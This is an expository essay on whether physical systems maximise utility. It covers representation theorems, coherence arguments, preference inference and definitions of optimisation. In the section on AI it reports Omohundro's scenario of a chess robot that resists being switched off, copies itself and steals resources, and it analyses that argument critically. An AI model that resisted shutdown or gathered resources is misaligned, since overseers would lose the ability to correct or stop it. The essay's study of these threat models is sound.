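# Whether physical agents optimise anything, and how far utility maximisation carries over from economics to AI

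## What it means to say that a system optimises

Utility maximisation is the standard account of choice in economics. An agent, which may be a person, a firm or a machine, ranks the outcomes its actions could bring about and takes the action that does best by that ranking. Economists use this account to explain why people buy insurance and how they invest. Writers on AI safety have borrowed it to forecast how machines far more capable than present ones would behave. Whether it suits that purpose depends on what it means to say that a physical system maximises utility, and people use that phrase to mean several quite different things.

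Some definitions first. An agent *prefers* tea to coffee if it would choose tea when offered both. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that a more preferred outcome gets a higher number. Most actions have uncertain results, so the theory works with *expected utility*, the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, introduces the idea with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected value in money is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. Expected utility replaces the pounds with utilities:

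EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(s, a)

Here *a* is an action and *s* runs over the possible states of the world. Cr(s) is the agent's degree of belief that *s* is the actual state, and U(s, a) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in *s*.

A *policy* is a rule from situations to actions, such as "take an umbrella whenever the sky is grey". A policy can be the best one available without anything in the agent having searched for it. Suppose that a programmer works out the best move for every position in a small chess endgame and stores the moves in a table. A machine that reads its moves from the table plays perfectly and compares nothing. It has *optimality*, the property of reaching the best available value of some measure, however it is reached. The work that filled the table was *optimisation*, a process that moves a system or its surroundings towards higher values of some measure. A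 *consequentialist agent* is narrower than either: it picks actions because of the outcomes it predicts from them, so that its choice changes when the predicted outcome or its value changes. (The word has nothing to do with morality here.)

### From gambling to AI

In the early eighteenth century, mathematicians valued a gamble at its average winnings. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli objected in 1738. His *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* describes a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket with an equal chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The old rule values the ticket at 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would be foolish to refuse to buy it at that price, because an extra ducat does less for someone who already has many. He supposed that each small gain adds utility in inverse proportion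 to existing wealth, which makes utility grow as the logarithm of wealth. By his formula, the ticket is worth about 1,300 ducats to a beggar who owns 100, and about 9,500 to a man who owns 100,000.

The same reasoning dealt with the St Petersburg paradox. In *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, Schmeidler and Wakker trace the concept of expected utility to this paradox. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and receives 2<sup>k</sup> dollars if that happens on flip *k*. Every possible *k* adds one dollar to the average winnings, so the average is infinite. Yet nobody would pay much to play, as Naudé (2023) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*.

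By the early twentieth century, some economists doubted that utility was a quantity. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the challenge from Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists". A person's choices can show that they prefer tea to coffee and coffee to milk, but any three numbers in the right order fit those choices equally well. If only the order of the numbers is meaningful, averaging them makes no sense.

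In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive an agent's utilities from its choices between lotteries. Suppose an agent likes *b* best, *a* least, and *c* somewhere in between. If *a* has utility 0 and *b* has utility 1, the utility of *c* is the probability of *b* in the lottery between *a* and *b* that the agent finds exactly as good as *c*. If that lottery has a one-in-five chance of *b*, the utility of *c* is 1/5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale, but once they are fixed, the agent's choices determine every other utility. The method works only for agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C).

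Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities to be objective chances, like those of dice. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to agents that can rely only on their own degrees of belief. In *Expected Utility Hypothesis*, Machina (2008) still called the theory the leading model of economic choice under uncertainty, despite evidence that people may systematically depart from it.

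Computer scientists then tried to build agents that fit the model. A standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defines AI as the study of agents that receive percepts and perform actions. In their account, each agent implements a function, called a policy, from what it has perceived to what it does. A "rational agent" is one whose policy scores well on its utility function. Naudé quotes two other computer scientists, Parkes and Wellman, who describe the field's aim as a "synthetic homo economicus", an artificial version of the perfectly rational agent in economic theory.

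In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to represent their goals as utility functions and to approximate rational economic behaviour, unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. This is a forecast about machines that nobody has yet designed, and it requires much more of the theory than economists or engineers had required.

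### Two readings of a utility function

A utility function may represent a real state of the agent, such as a strength of desire that helps to cause its choices. Bernoulli meant utility in this sense, as the good that a ducat did its owner. Or the function may only summarise choices, as a pupil's average mark summarises exam results without causing them. The mathematics does not distinguish these two interpretations. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* describes the 1944 hypothesis as formally identical to Bernoulli's, with a somewhat different interpretation. The encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* compares its framework to the economist Paul Samuelson's "revealed preference", which infers what people prefer from what they choose.

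On the real-state reading, utility can describe a real mental state without the brain storing numbers, just as a pencil has a real length although we choose whether to measure it in centimetres or inches. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes this comparison, and adds that psychologists gave up on defining desires purely by behaviour because they found it hard to explain even simple animals without inner states such as goals. Choices may still be the best evidence for those states.

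Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of the summary reading in 1953. He proposed predicting an expert billiards player's shots by supposing that the player knows the equations for the best directions of travel, judges the angles exactly by eye and calculates almost instantly. No player does this, and one who is asked how he chooses a shot may reply that he just figures it out. Friedman still expected excellent predictions, because a player who could not somehow reach much the same shots would not be an expert. He argued likewise that firms behave *as if* they calculated the most profitable course, because firms that stray far from it tend to lose money and close. He also gave the example of the leaves of a tree, which lie as if each one sought the most sunlight, though growth alone puts them there.

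People who cite Friedman often leave out his condition that a model of this kind must specify the circumstances in which it works. The formula for bodies falling in a vacuum works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof but badly for a feather. The billiards model would begin to fail if someone changed the cloth on the table for a slower one. A player who really solved equations could account for the new friction, but one who relied on trained habit would miss for a while, even though a spectator could not have told them apart on the old cloth.

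### Four claims

"This system maximises utility" can therefore mean at least four things.

- The *representation claim*: it is possible to write down the system's behaviour as maximising some utility function.
- The *prediction claim*: a simple utility function predicts the system's behaviour in new situations better than rival descriptions do.
- The *mechanism claim*: the system internally represents outcomes, evaluates them and chooses by the evaluation.
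- The *convergence claim*: systems come to fit the prediction and mechanism claims better as they become more capable.

With no limits on the utility function, the representation claim is true of everything. Bales does this by assigning positive utility to each action the system in fact takes and zero to every other. Even behaviour that looks plainly irrational can then be represented as maximising utility. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It seems to have paid three pence to end up where it started. But if outcomes are dated, we can say that the agent prefers a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3, which makes its trades perfectly rational.

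The prediction claim is stronger because it can fail. To support it, someone has to specify a simple utility function before seeing the new behaviour, then predict that behaviour better than people who use another description. Bales's recipe is useless for this because it yields a function only after the behaviour has occurred.

The mechanism claim is instead about what happens inside the system. Friedman's leaves might satisfy the prediction claim over some range of conditions, but they evaluate nothing. Conversely, a person who weighs outcomes carefully but has tangled values and poor arithmetic is a consequentialist agent whom no simple function predicts well. So evidence for either claim gives some support to the other but does not establish it.

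The convergence claim is about a trend across many systems. A single chess program that fits the mechanism claim perfectly does little to support the convergence claim, which could be true even if every AI system in use today fitted the mechanism claim badly.

### A ball, a thermostat, a bacterium and a chess program

A ball released on the side of a bowl settles at the bottom. The representation claim holds trivially, because we can define utility as the negative of the ball's height. This function also predicts where the ball will rest in other smooth bowls. But if the bowl has a ridge with a shallow dip on one side and a deep one on the other, a ball released gently in the shallow dip will stay there, whereas something that maximised this utility would cross the ridge. The prediction claim fails because ordinary mechanics predicts more, giving the resting place in both bowls as well as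 the ball's path and timing. The mechanism claim also fails, since nothing in the ball represents the bottom of the bowl.

A thermostat is a harder case. "It switches the heating on when its sensor reads below 20 degrees" predicts its behaviour better than "it keeps the room at 20 degrees", and is just as short. The second description predicts well in rooms the thermostat has never been in, and on days when somebody leaves a window open, but it fails if someone holds a candle under the sensor, because the heating then stays off while the room goes cold. The mechanism compares a reading with a target, but doesn't predict what either setting of the switch would bring about. If the boiler is disconnected, the thermostat goes on switching as before, which a consequentialist agent aware of the change would have no reason to do.

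The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds sugar by swimming in fairly straight runs, separated by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. It tumbles less often if the sugar concentration has risen over the last few seconds, so it drifts towards higher concentrations. The description "It goes where the sugar is" works across a wide range of gradients and requires no biochemistry, so the prediction claim does fairly well for someone who wants to know only where a colony will end up. It does worse when an experimenter supplies a chemical look-alike that attracts the bacterium but does not feed it, because the tumbling rule then predicts correctly and the sugar-seeking description does not. The cell keeps a trace of its recent past, but the tumbling rule involves no representation of where a run will lead, so the mechanism claim fails.

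A traditional chess program lists its legal moves, searches several moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches and plays the move that leads to the best score, assuming good replies. Someone who knows only that the program plays to win can predict that it will avoid a simple checkmate, even in a new position, and can make a good guess at the result of the game. The code predicts every move exactly, but only by repeating the program's computation, and no other description as short as "it plays to win" predicts nearly as well. The prediction claim therefore holds, except when the program blunders because the consequences lie beyond the depth of its search. The mechanism claim also holds, because reversing the sign of the scores would make the same program play to lose.

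But the only outcomes the program represents are board positions. It does not represent its power supply, its owner or tomorrow's game. A system can choose for the sake of outcomes, in the full sense of the mechanism claim, even if it represents only a narrow range of them.

### Why the difference matters for AI

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on his paper, uses a chess player to make the opposite point. His chess player is a powerful robot that acts in the physical world. He predicts that it will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources unless its builders are very careful. Being turned off is a very bad outcome by the robot's utility function, because it could then play no more chess.

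For this to follow, the robot's utility function must cover games won in the world at large, and it must still govern the robot's behaviour when someone reaches for the plug, a situation the robot may never have met. The robot must also have some way of connecting the plug with future chess. These conditions fall under the prediction and mechanism claims. The representation claim does not support the conclusion, because a robot that lets its owner switch it off also maximises a utility function, one that assigns a high number to doing so.

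The best-known theorems, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's from 1944, show that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. This is a representation claim, though a stricter one than Bales's recipe. *AI prediction case study 5*, which assesses Omohundro's forecast, points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a utility maximiser.

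Bales holds that, for predicting what an AI will do, it does not matter whether the AI calculates expected utilities or only behaves as if it did. That seems right if we already know that the "as if" description will hold in the situations we care about. But a machine that nobody has built has no record of behaviour to check, so knowing its mechanism would be one of the few grounds for trusting the description outside familiar conditions.

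Bales's own remedy is to restrict the utility functions that one may attribute to future AI, either by studying present techniques, since future AI may be built with their descendants, or by arguing that capable systems will tend to fit simple functions. One candidate function adds 1 for every chess game won, at any time or place, with no upper limit. A system that fitted this function could well have reason to gather resources and stay switched on. But someone would have to show that real systems come to fit functions of that kind. As Bales concedes, this requires substantive knowledge of the systems, which is hard to get before they exist.

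## What utility representation theorems prove

The most exact form of the representation claim is von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 theorem. It concerns choices between *lotteries*, which assign a probability to each possible outcome, such as 60% to winning $100 and 40% to winning nothing. A sure thing is a lottery with only one outcome. We write L ≽ M if an agent finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M, and L ∼ M if it is indifferent between them. The lottery pL + (1 − p)N yields L with probability p and N otherwise.

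The theorem rests on four axioms.

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. The agent can compare anything with anything.
- *Transitivity*: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- *Continuity*: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is a probability p for which pL + (1 − p)N ∼ M. Someone who likes pennies but would not accept even the tiniest added risk of death to gain one violates this axiom.
- *Independence*: L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every lottery N and every p above 0. If you prefer tea to coffee, you also prefer a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.

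Suppose that there are finitely many outcomes. Then an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that

L ≽ M if and only if Σ L(x) u(x) ≥ Σ M(x) u(x)

Here L(x) is the probability of outcome x under L, so each side is an expected utility. The function u is unique except for its scale and zero point, so any other function v that works in this formula has the form v(x) = a·u(x) + b, with a > 0.

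The proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem defines u(x) by comparing x with gambles between the best outcome, *b*, and the worst outcome, *w*. Continuity guarantees that the agent finds one of these gambles exactly as good as x, and u(x) is the chance of *b* in that gamble. By independence, the agent finds a lottery L equally good if we replace every outcome with its matching gamble. The new lottery has only two possible results, *b* and *w*, and the total chance of *b* is Σ L(x) u(x), where L(x) is the chance of x in L. This sum is the expected utility of L. Independence also implies that the agent prefers a larger chance of *b*, so it ranks lotteries by expected utility.

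### A worked example

Suppose an agent is indifferent between $50 for sure and a 60% chance of $100, with nothing otherwise. Set u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. Then

u(50) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

The agent now faces a new choice, between a 90% chance of $50 and a 50% chance of $100. The expected utilities are 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the agent satisfies the axioms, it will take the 90% chance of $50, although the average winnings are lower ($45 against $50). An agent that took the other gamble would have broken an axiom or changed its preferences.

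If we multiply every utility by 100 and add 10, the values for $0, $50 and $100 become 10, 70 and 110. The two gambles now score 64 and 60, and the choice is the same. The ratio of u(100) to u(50) falls from about 1.67 to about 1.57, so its size has no significance. Comparisons between differences do not change. On both scales, the step from $0 to $50 adds 1.5 times as much utility as the step from $50 to $100.

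So the theorem compresses a great deal of information. With 100 outcomes, there are 4,950 pairs an agent could be asked to choose between, and infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes. If the agent satisfies the axioms, 100 numbers determine all of its choices. The theorem also shows which patterns of choice would refute the theory. This helps with prediction and understanding, which the economists Dekel and Lipman, in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory* (2010), regard as the goals of descriptive economic theory.

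The axioms of utility representation theorems don't limit which outcomes an agent wants, so any outcome can have high utility. An agent can satisfy them and still prefer $0 to $100, or prefer being switched off to staying on.

### Why the theorem does not reveal a mechanism

The theorem takes the agent's preferences as given and uses utilities to represent them. Explaining a choice by saying that the chosen option had more utility is circular if "more utility" only means that the agent would choose it.

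Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, compare representing an agent as a utility maximiser to representing a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. The representation is possible, but it does not make the machine a teller. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his dispositions to choose unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain action would do so, yet he acts to keep her safe. His preferences, understood as dispositions to choose, still satisfy the axioms, so the theorem assigns him the same utilities as before, even though they no longer describe his state of mind.

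Someone might object that a mind's choices could not be so completely unrelated to its desires. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this objection adds a premise about psychology that the theorem does not contain. Machines provide less far-fetched examples. The theorem assigns the same utilities to a chess program that searches and to a table that stores the program's moves, although only the program compares outcomes.

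The uniqueness part of the theorem does not show that an agent calculates expected utility either. The utility function is unique, up to scale and zero point, only if lotteries are scored by averaging utilities. Other scoring rules work with other numbers. In the example above, we can replace each utility u with 2<sup>u</sup>, which gives 1 for $0, about 1.52 for $50 and 2 for $100. We then score a lottery by raising each number to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. The sure $50 scores about 1.52, and so does the 60% chance of $100, because 2<sup>0.6</sup> × 1<sup>0.4</sup> ≈ 1.52. This rule ranks all lotteries the same way expected utility does, because the logarithm of the new score is proportional to the old one. We therefore cannot tell from an agent's choices which of the two calculations it performs, or whether it performs either.

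The same freedom exists for beliefs. Theorems like Savage's derive an agent's probabilities from its preferences as well as its utilities. The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that numbers which are not probabilities can fit the same preferences. Meacham and Weisberg illustrate this by replacing each probability p below 1 with

f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2

A probability of 0 becomes −1, 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.9 becomes 8. The new numbers rank events in the same order, but they can be negative, have no upper limit and do not add up as probabilities must. An agent whose degrees of belief were these numbers could make all the same choices by following a different decision rule. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise holds that these theorems give no indication that the probabilities constructed from preferences are the agent's actual degrees of belief.

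Zynda responded by treating all such sets of numbers as different notations for one state of mind. On his view, there is a fact about whether someone thinks rain more likely than snow, but not about whether they think it *much* more likely. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. People hardly need to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. They would take a little longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one, and the natural explanation is that their degrees of belief are closer together in that case. Thinking time therefore provides evidence about a person's state of mind that their final choice does not.

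### Shah's construction

The theorems assume that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Writers on AI safety call this *coherence*, and some have argued that a highly capable AI would be coherent and therefore dangerous. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that coherence alone excludes no behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits the point to him and explains that whatever an agent did, it could have had a utility function that ranks the resulting history above every other.

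Shah's construction extends Bales's recipe to a complete policy. Let *h* be the history up to some moment, meaning everything the system has observed and done so far, and let π(h) be the action that its policy prescribes next. Now define

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise

Over 1,000 steps, the system scores 1,000 however the environment responds, because π specifies an action for every possible history. Any policy that might ever depart from π has a lower expected score, so π maximises expected utility, whatever π is.

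(The construction needs a small repair if the system's actions can affect how long it runs. A system might then gain by disobeying π once in order to survive for longer and collect more points. To prevent this, we can set the utility of every step after the first departure to 0.)

Suppose a robot's motors twitch according to a fixed list of random numbers. If we assign it a utility function that awards a point for each listed twitch made at the prescribed time, the robot is a perfect maximiser. If a motor burns out, we can include its stillness in the policy too, and the robot still gets the maximum score. A robot whose goal was to twitch as much as possible would also maximise a utility function, but unlike the first, it would give its owners cause for concern, because it would have reason to prevent its motors from burning out and to secure a supply of electricity.

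The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not specify what counts as an outcome, so it does not exclude Shah's function. If outcomes are bundles of fruit, the same bundle can appear in many choices, and those choices can conflict. But if they are complete histories of the world, each occurs at most once, so no series of observed choices can rank one history both above and below another.

Shah thinks people are quite likely to build AI systems that have goals, but that the reasons for expecting this have to come from facts about what people want to build and how they train it. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence is also a reason to expect goals. Their disagreement is partly about "money pumps", which are series of trades that make an agent with circular preferences lose money.

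### Redescribing the options

Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. No utility function over A, B and C fits these choices, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

We can remove the cycle by describing the outcomes more finely, as we did by dating the fruit trades, so that "A when B was on offer" and "A when C was on offer" count as different outcomes. The three choices then involve six outcomes instead of three, and we can give utility 1 to the three that the person took and 0 to the three that the person refused. But each outcome now appears in only one choice, so we could have fitted utilities to any other set of three answers just as well, and the description predicts nothing.

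Some redescriptions of outcomes are still reasonable. Suppose a guest takes the small slice of cake when the plate holds a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice when there is also a large one. These choices look inconsistent if outcomes are just slices, but they make sense if the guest dislikes taking the largest slice on the plate. If that explanation is right, the same guest should also leave the largest potato. An observer could check that, or ask the guest.

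Meacham and Weisberg describe a harder case. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, though the saving is $10 both times. Perhaps these shoppers especially enjoy a large percentage discount, in which case they may be maximising utility. But if we count every impulse, bias and habit as part of what people want, utility is just whatever part of their preferences their beliefs don't explain, and it is true but uninformative to say that people maximise it.

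### Putting limits on the utility function

The natural reply to Shah is that nobody had such functions in mind. If we restrict what a utility function may depend on, most behaviour no longer maximises one, so the claim that a system maximises utility can again be false. But each restriction adds an assumption about the system.

One option is to let utility depend only on the resulting state of the world, not on the actions that led there. Two actions that lead to the same state must then have the same utility. If the robot's arm returns to its starting position after each twitch, and nothing else has changed, the function cannot assign twitching a higher utility than keeping still. Shah's construction therefore fails, unless the state includes a record of past actions, which a real computer's memory often contains. Even under this restriction, a trader who pays three pence to get back the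 apple he started with could be maximising a function of the final state, if he prefers having less money.

This option assumes that the system cares only about how the world ends up, not how it gets there. Shah sees no reason to grant that in advance, and people do not seem to be like this, since they care whether they won a prize honestly. Training could provide a reason to assume it of an AI, because a developer who rewards a system only for results, such as a program that passes its tests, is selecting for behaviour that brings those results about. Whether that argument succeeds depends on facts about training and not on the theorem.

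Another option is to admit only simple functions. In a reply to Shah, Ronny Fernandez accepts that every system maximises something, but proposes that a system is goal-directed only when the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as an expected utility maximiser. A program could predict the twitching robot by modelling the whole world, working out the effects of every possible movement and selecting the one that Shah's function favours. But a program that prints "it twitches again" would be far shorter and just as accurate, so the test excludes the robot. A chess program passes, because the shorter way to predict its moves is to treat it as a maximiser. This test is close to the prediction claim.

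It assumes that we can compare simplicity without depending much on the choice of programming language. It also has a looser version, on which a system is goal-directed for *you* if treating it as a maximiser is your most efficient way of predicting it. Shah objects that people who know little about computers often predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptop wants something, yet they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. This objection seems right against the looser version, which depends on what the observer knows as well as on the system itself. It has less force against a comparison of program lengths, since an engineer could write a better program than the laptop's owner.

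Economists usually take a third approach, which is to fix a list of goods in advance, such as money or quantities of food and fuel, and count more of each as better. The trader who ends up three pence poorer then violates the theory, and so do the shoppers if the list contains only money and travelling time. Afriat's theorem gives the exact conditions under which a utility function of this kind fits data on purchases. This approach assumes that the observer already knows what the agent cares about. That is often a fair guess for shoppers, because money buys most of the other things they might want. Nobody has a comparable list for an AI system whose goals we are trying to discover.

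### Separating goals from mistakes

Real agents make mistakes, so an observer has to infer both an agent's goals and how badly it pursues them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to do this.

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a *reward function* R and a *planner* p. The reward function gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's actual policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add nothing.

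Even then, every reward function is compatible with the policy. The proof takes one line: pair the reward function with a planner that ignores it and outputs π regardless. A beginner who keeps losing at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. Three pairs are especially crude:

- The person wants nothing. The reward is 0 everywhere, and the planner produces π by itself.
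- The person is perfectly rational. The reward is 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, which is Shah's function again, and the planner picks the action with the highest score.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational. The reward is −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest score.

Scientists normally reject silly hypotheses like these by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given any compatible pair, a short piece of code can compute π by applying the planner to the reward function. Given π, another short piece of code can build any of the three crude pairs. Each crude pair's program is therefore at most slightly longer than that of the simplest compatible pair, so simplicity gives almost no reason to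 reject it. Simplicity also barely distinguishes a reward function from its opposite. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does the pair made of −R and a planner that reverses the sign before it starts, and the two programs differ in length only by the code for the minus signs.

A machine that is supposed to help a person has no safe policy if it knows nothing about the person's reward function. This follows from an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which Armstrong and Mindermann cite. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its score falls short of the best achievable score by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

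The proof depends on a reasonable choice of programming language. One could invent a language in which the symbol "0" stands for the correct pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the crude pairs are *simpler* than any pair a sensible person would accept. They point to experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A program that fully described a person would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, which would make the program longer.

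Armstrong and Mindermann's result is less damaging for a system whose workings we can inspect, because their observer sees only behaviour. For a traditional chess program, the shortest program that produces its policy is probably a search for winning positions. The pair that assigns the program no goal must still contain that search, in the planner instead of the reward. But anyone with access to the code can reverse the sign of the program's scores, and the change in its play gives good reason to call winning its goal.

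People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that they cannot have learned these assumptions from observing behaviour alone. Designers would need to build some of these assumptions into a machine meant to infer human preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a machine given a reasonable set could learn the rest from data.

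## Definitions of optimisation for physical systems

Physicists can describe the flight of a thrown ball as the solution to a minimisation problem. At each moment of the flight, they subtract the ball's potential energy from its kinetic energy, then add up the differences from start to finish. They call the total the *action*:

S = ∫ (½mv² − mgh) dt

Here m is the ball's mass, v its speed, h its height and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. Suppose someone throws a 1 kg ball straight up and catches it at the same height one second later. Among the flights that would fit this description are those of the form h(t) = a·t(1 − t), where a larger *a* means a higher peak. For these, the action works out at

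S = (a² − 9.8a) / 6

The action is 0 if the ball stays in the hand (a = 0) or rises to 2.45 metres (a = 9.8). A real ball follows the path with the lowest action, about −4, where a = 4.9 and the ball rises to 1.2 metres.

The name of this rule, the *principle of least action*, is slightly wrong. The rule requires only that the action be *stationary*, which means that tiny changes to the path make almost no difference to the action. This can happen at a maximum as well as at a minimum. Light obeys a similar principle for travel time. In a circular room 10 metres across with mirrored walls, suppose a lamp and a camera are on opposite sides of the centre, each 3 metres from it. Light from the lamp can reach the camera by bouncing off a point on the wall that is equally far from both, a route of 11.7 metres. Every other route with one bounce is shorter, except the mirror image of this one on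 the opposite wall, so light does not always minimise its travel time.

Neither the ball nor the light compares paths. At each instant gravity changes the ball's velocity, and the whole path follows from that. The catcher's hand is in the calculation only because we chose it as the end point. If a gust blows the ball sideways, the ball follows another path of stationary action to a different place instead of steering back to the hand. So the action ranks paths between two end points that are already fixed, whereas a utility function ranks outcomes. The action doesn't support the prediction claim either, because Newton's laws predict exactly the same flight.

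To distinguish physical systems that optimise from those that do not, we need a definition that requires more than an extremum.

### Targets and disturbances

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Alex Flint proposed calling a system an *optimising system* if it tends to move into a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even when something disturbs it along the way. Mathematicians have long studied such targets, which they call attractors.

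One of his examples is a computer that finds the square root of two. Its program stores a guess, x, and repeatedly adjusts it in whichever direction reduces (x² − 2)². If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, it still returns to 1.414, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like this. A guess of −1 is outside the basin, and the program would settle at −1.414 instead. A team of builders with a blueprint is also part of an optimising system, because if someone knocks down a wall at night, they rebuild it the next day. A satellite is not an optimising system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

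A ball in a smooth bowl barely qualifies as an optimising system. It rolls back to the bottom after a push, but a small barrier will stop it. Flint imagines adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over the barrier, so the two together withstand more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone, which Flint treats as a difference of degree.

The robot also makes the system fragile in a new way, since cutting one wire might disable it. A tiny change to the robot's memory might instead make it carry the ball to the rim. Flint calls this capacity to be redirected by a small change *retargetability*. A ball by itself has none, because no tiny change to it will make it roll uphill. Like reversing the sign of a chess program's scores, retargetability is some evidence for the mechanism claim, because it suggests that the system contains something that stands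 for the goal. But a system can meet Flint's definition without being retargetable. A tree qualifies because it grows towards its full size and can sprout again from a stump, even though changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the DNA in all its cells.

The definition requires a way to measure the size of a set of states. The universe drifts towards disorder, but almost all of its possible states are disordered, so the target is nearly as large as the basin. Flint therefore counts the universe as an extremely weak optimising system at best. The definition also excludes some things that most people would call optimisation. For example, a program that finds the lowest point of a curve in one step of algebra is excluded because it has no running guess that would recover if someone changed it.

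### Optimisation power in bits

An older proposal ignores the route and looks at how improbable the result is. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a preference ordering over outcomes and a way of counting them. If all outcomes are equally likely without optimisation, then

optimisation power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the actual one)

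Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes and a system produces the fourth best. Four outcomes are at least that good, so its optimisation power is log₂(1,024 ÷ 4) = 8 bits. Each further bit halves the number of outcomes that are at least as good, so producing the best outcome takes 10 bits.

This number depends heavily on what would have happened anyway. If one of the best four outcomes would have occurred half the time without the system, the same result counts as only 1 bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such measures, therefore includes a "default distribution", which can represent what we would expect if the system did nothing. What doing nothing means is fairly clear for a robot with an off switch, but much less clear for a tree or a company.

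We also need a way to choose the preference ordering. Suppose 30 coin flips produce a random-looking string of heads and tails. If we say that some mind wanted exactly that string, we have to credit it with 30 bits of optimisation power. Bales used the same trick to fit a utility function to any behaviour. Yudkowsky rules it out by requiring that a statement of what the mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten our description of later events by more than the statement's own length. A preference for one particular string fails this test because it takes as long to state as the string.

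He also requires that there be no better description that avoids talk of optimisation. If a coin always comes up heads, we gain nothing by adding that it *wants* to. Talk of goals is useful when we can predict that a system will reach some narrow result but cannot predict its intermediate steps in detail, as with the chess program that plays to win. The requirement also excludes the thrown ball, which would otherwise have an enormous score because it takes the path with the least action out of infinitely many.

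To judge whether an optimiser is present, we need to know how likely the result would be with one as well as without one. The number of bits reflects only how unlikely the result would be without one, so it doesn't measure the strength of the evidence for an optimiser. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post supposed we knew that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits would then be evidence against an optimiser, even though chance alone would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

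### The bottle cap

Under a simpler definition, a system optimises for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be without the system, or with the system's parts scrambled at random. The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan gave a counterexample in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, and much more of the water would end up outside if the cap were missing or its plastic were scrambled. The cap is therefore an optimiser under this definition, although Filan argued that it plainly is not one.

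A simple count of bits also gives the wrong answer for the bottle cap. Water molecules can be scattered around a room in far more ways than they can be arranged inside a bottle, so keeping them in looks like hitting a very small target. Flint's definition correctly excludes the cap, because a molecule moved outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. The water only stays in states it already occupied, so the target is no smaller than the basin.

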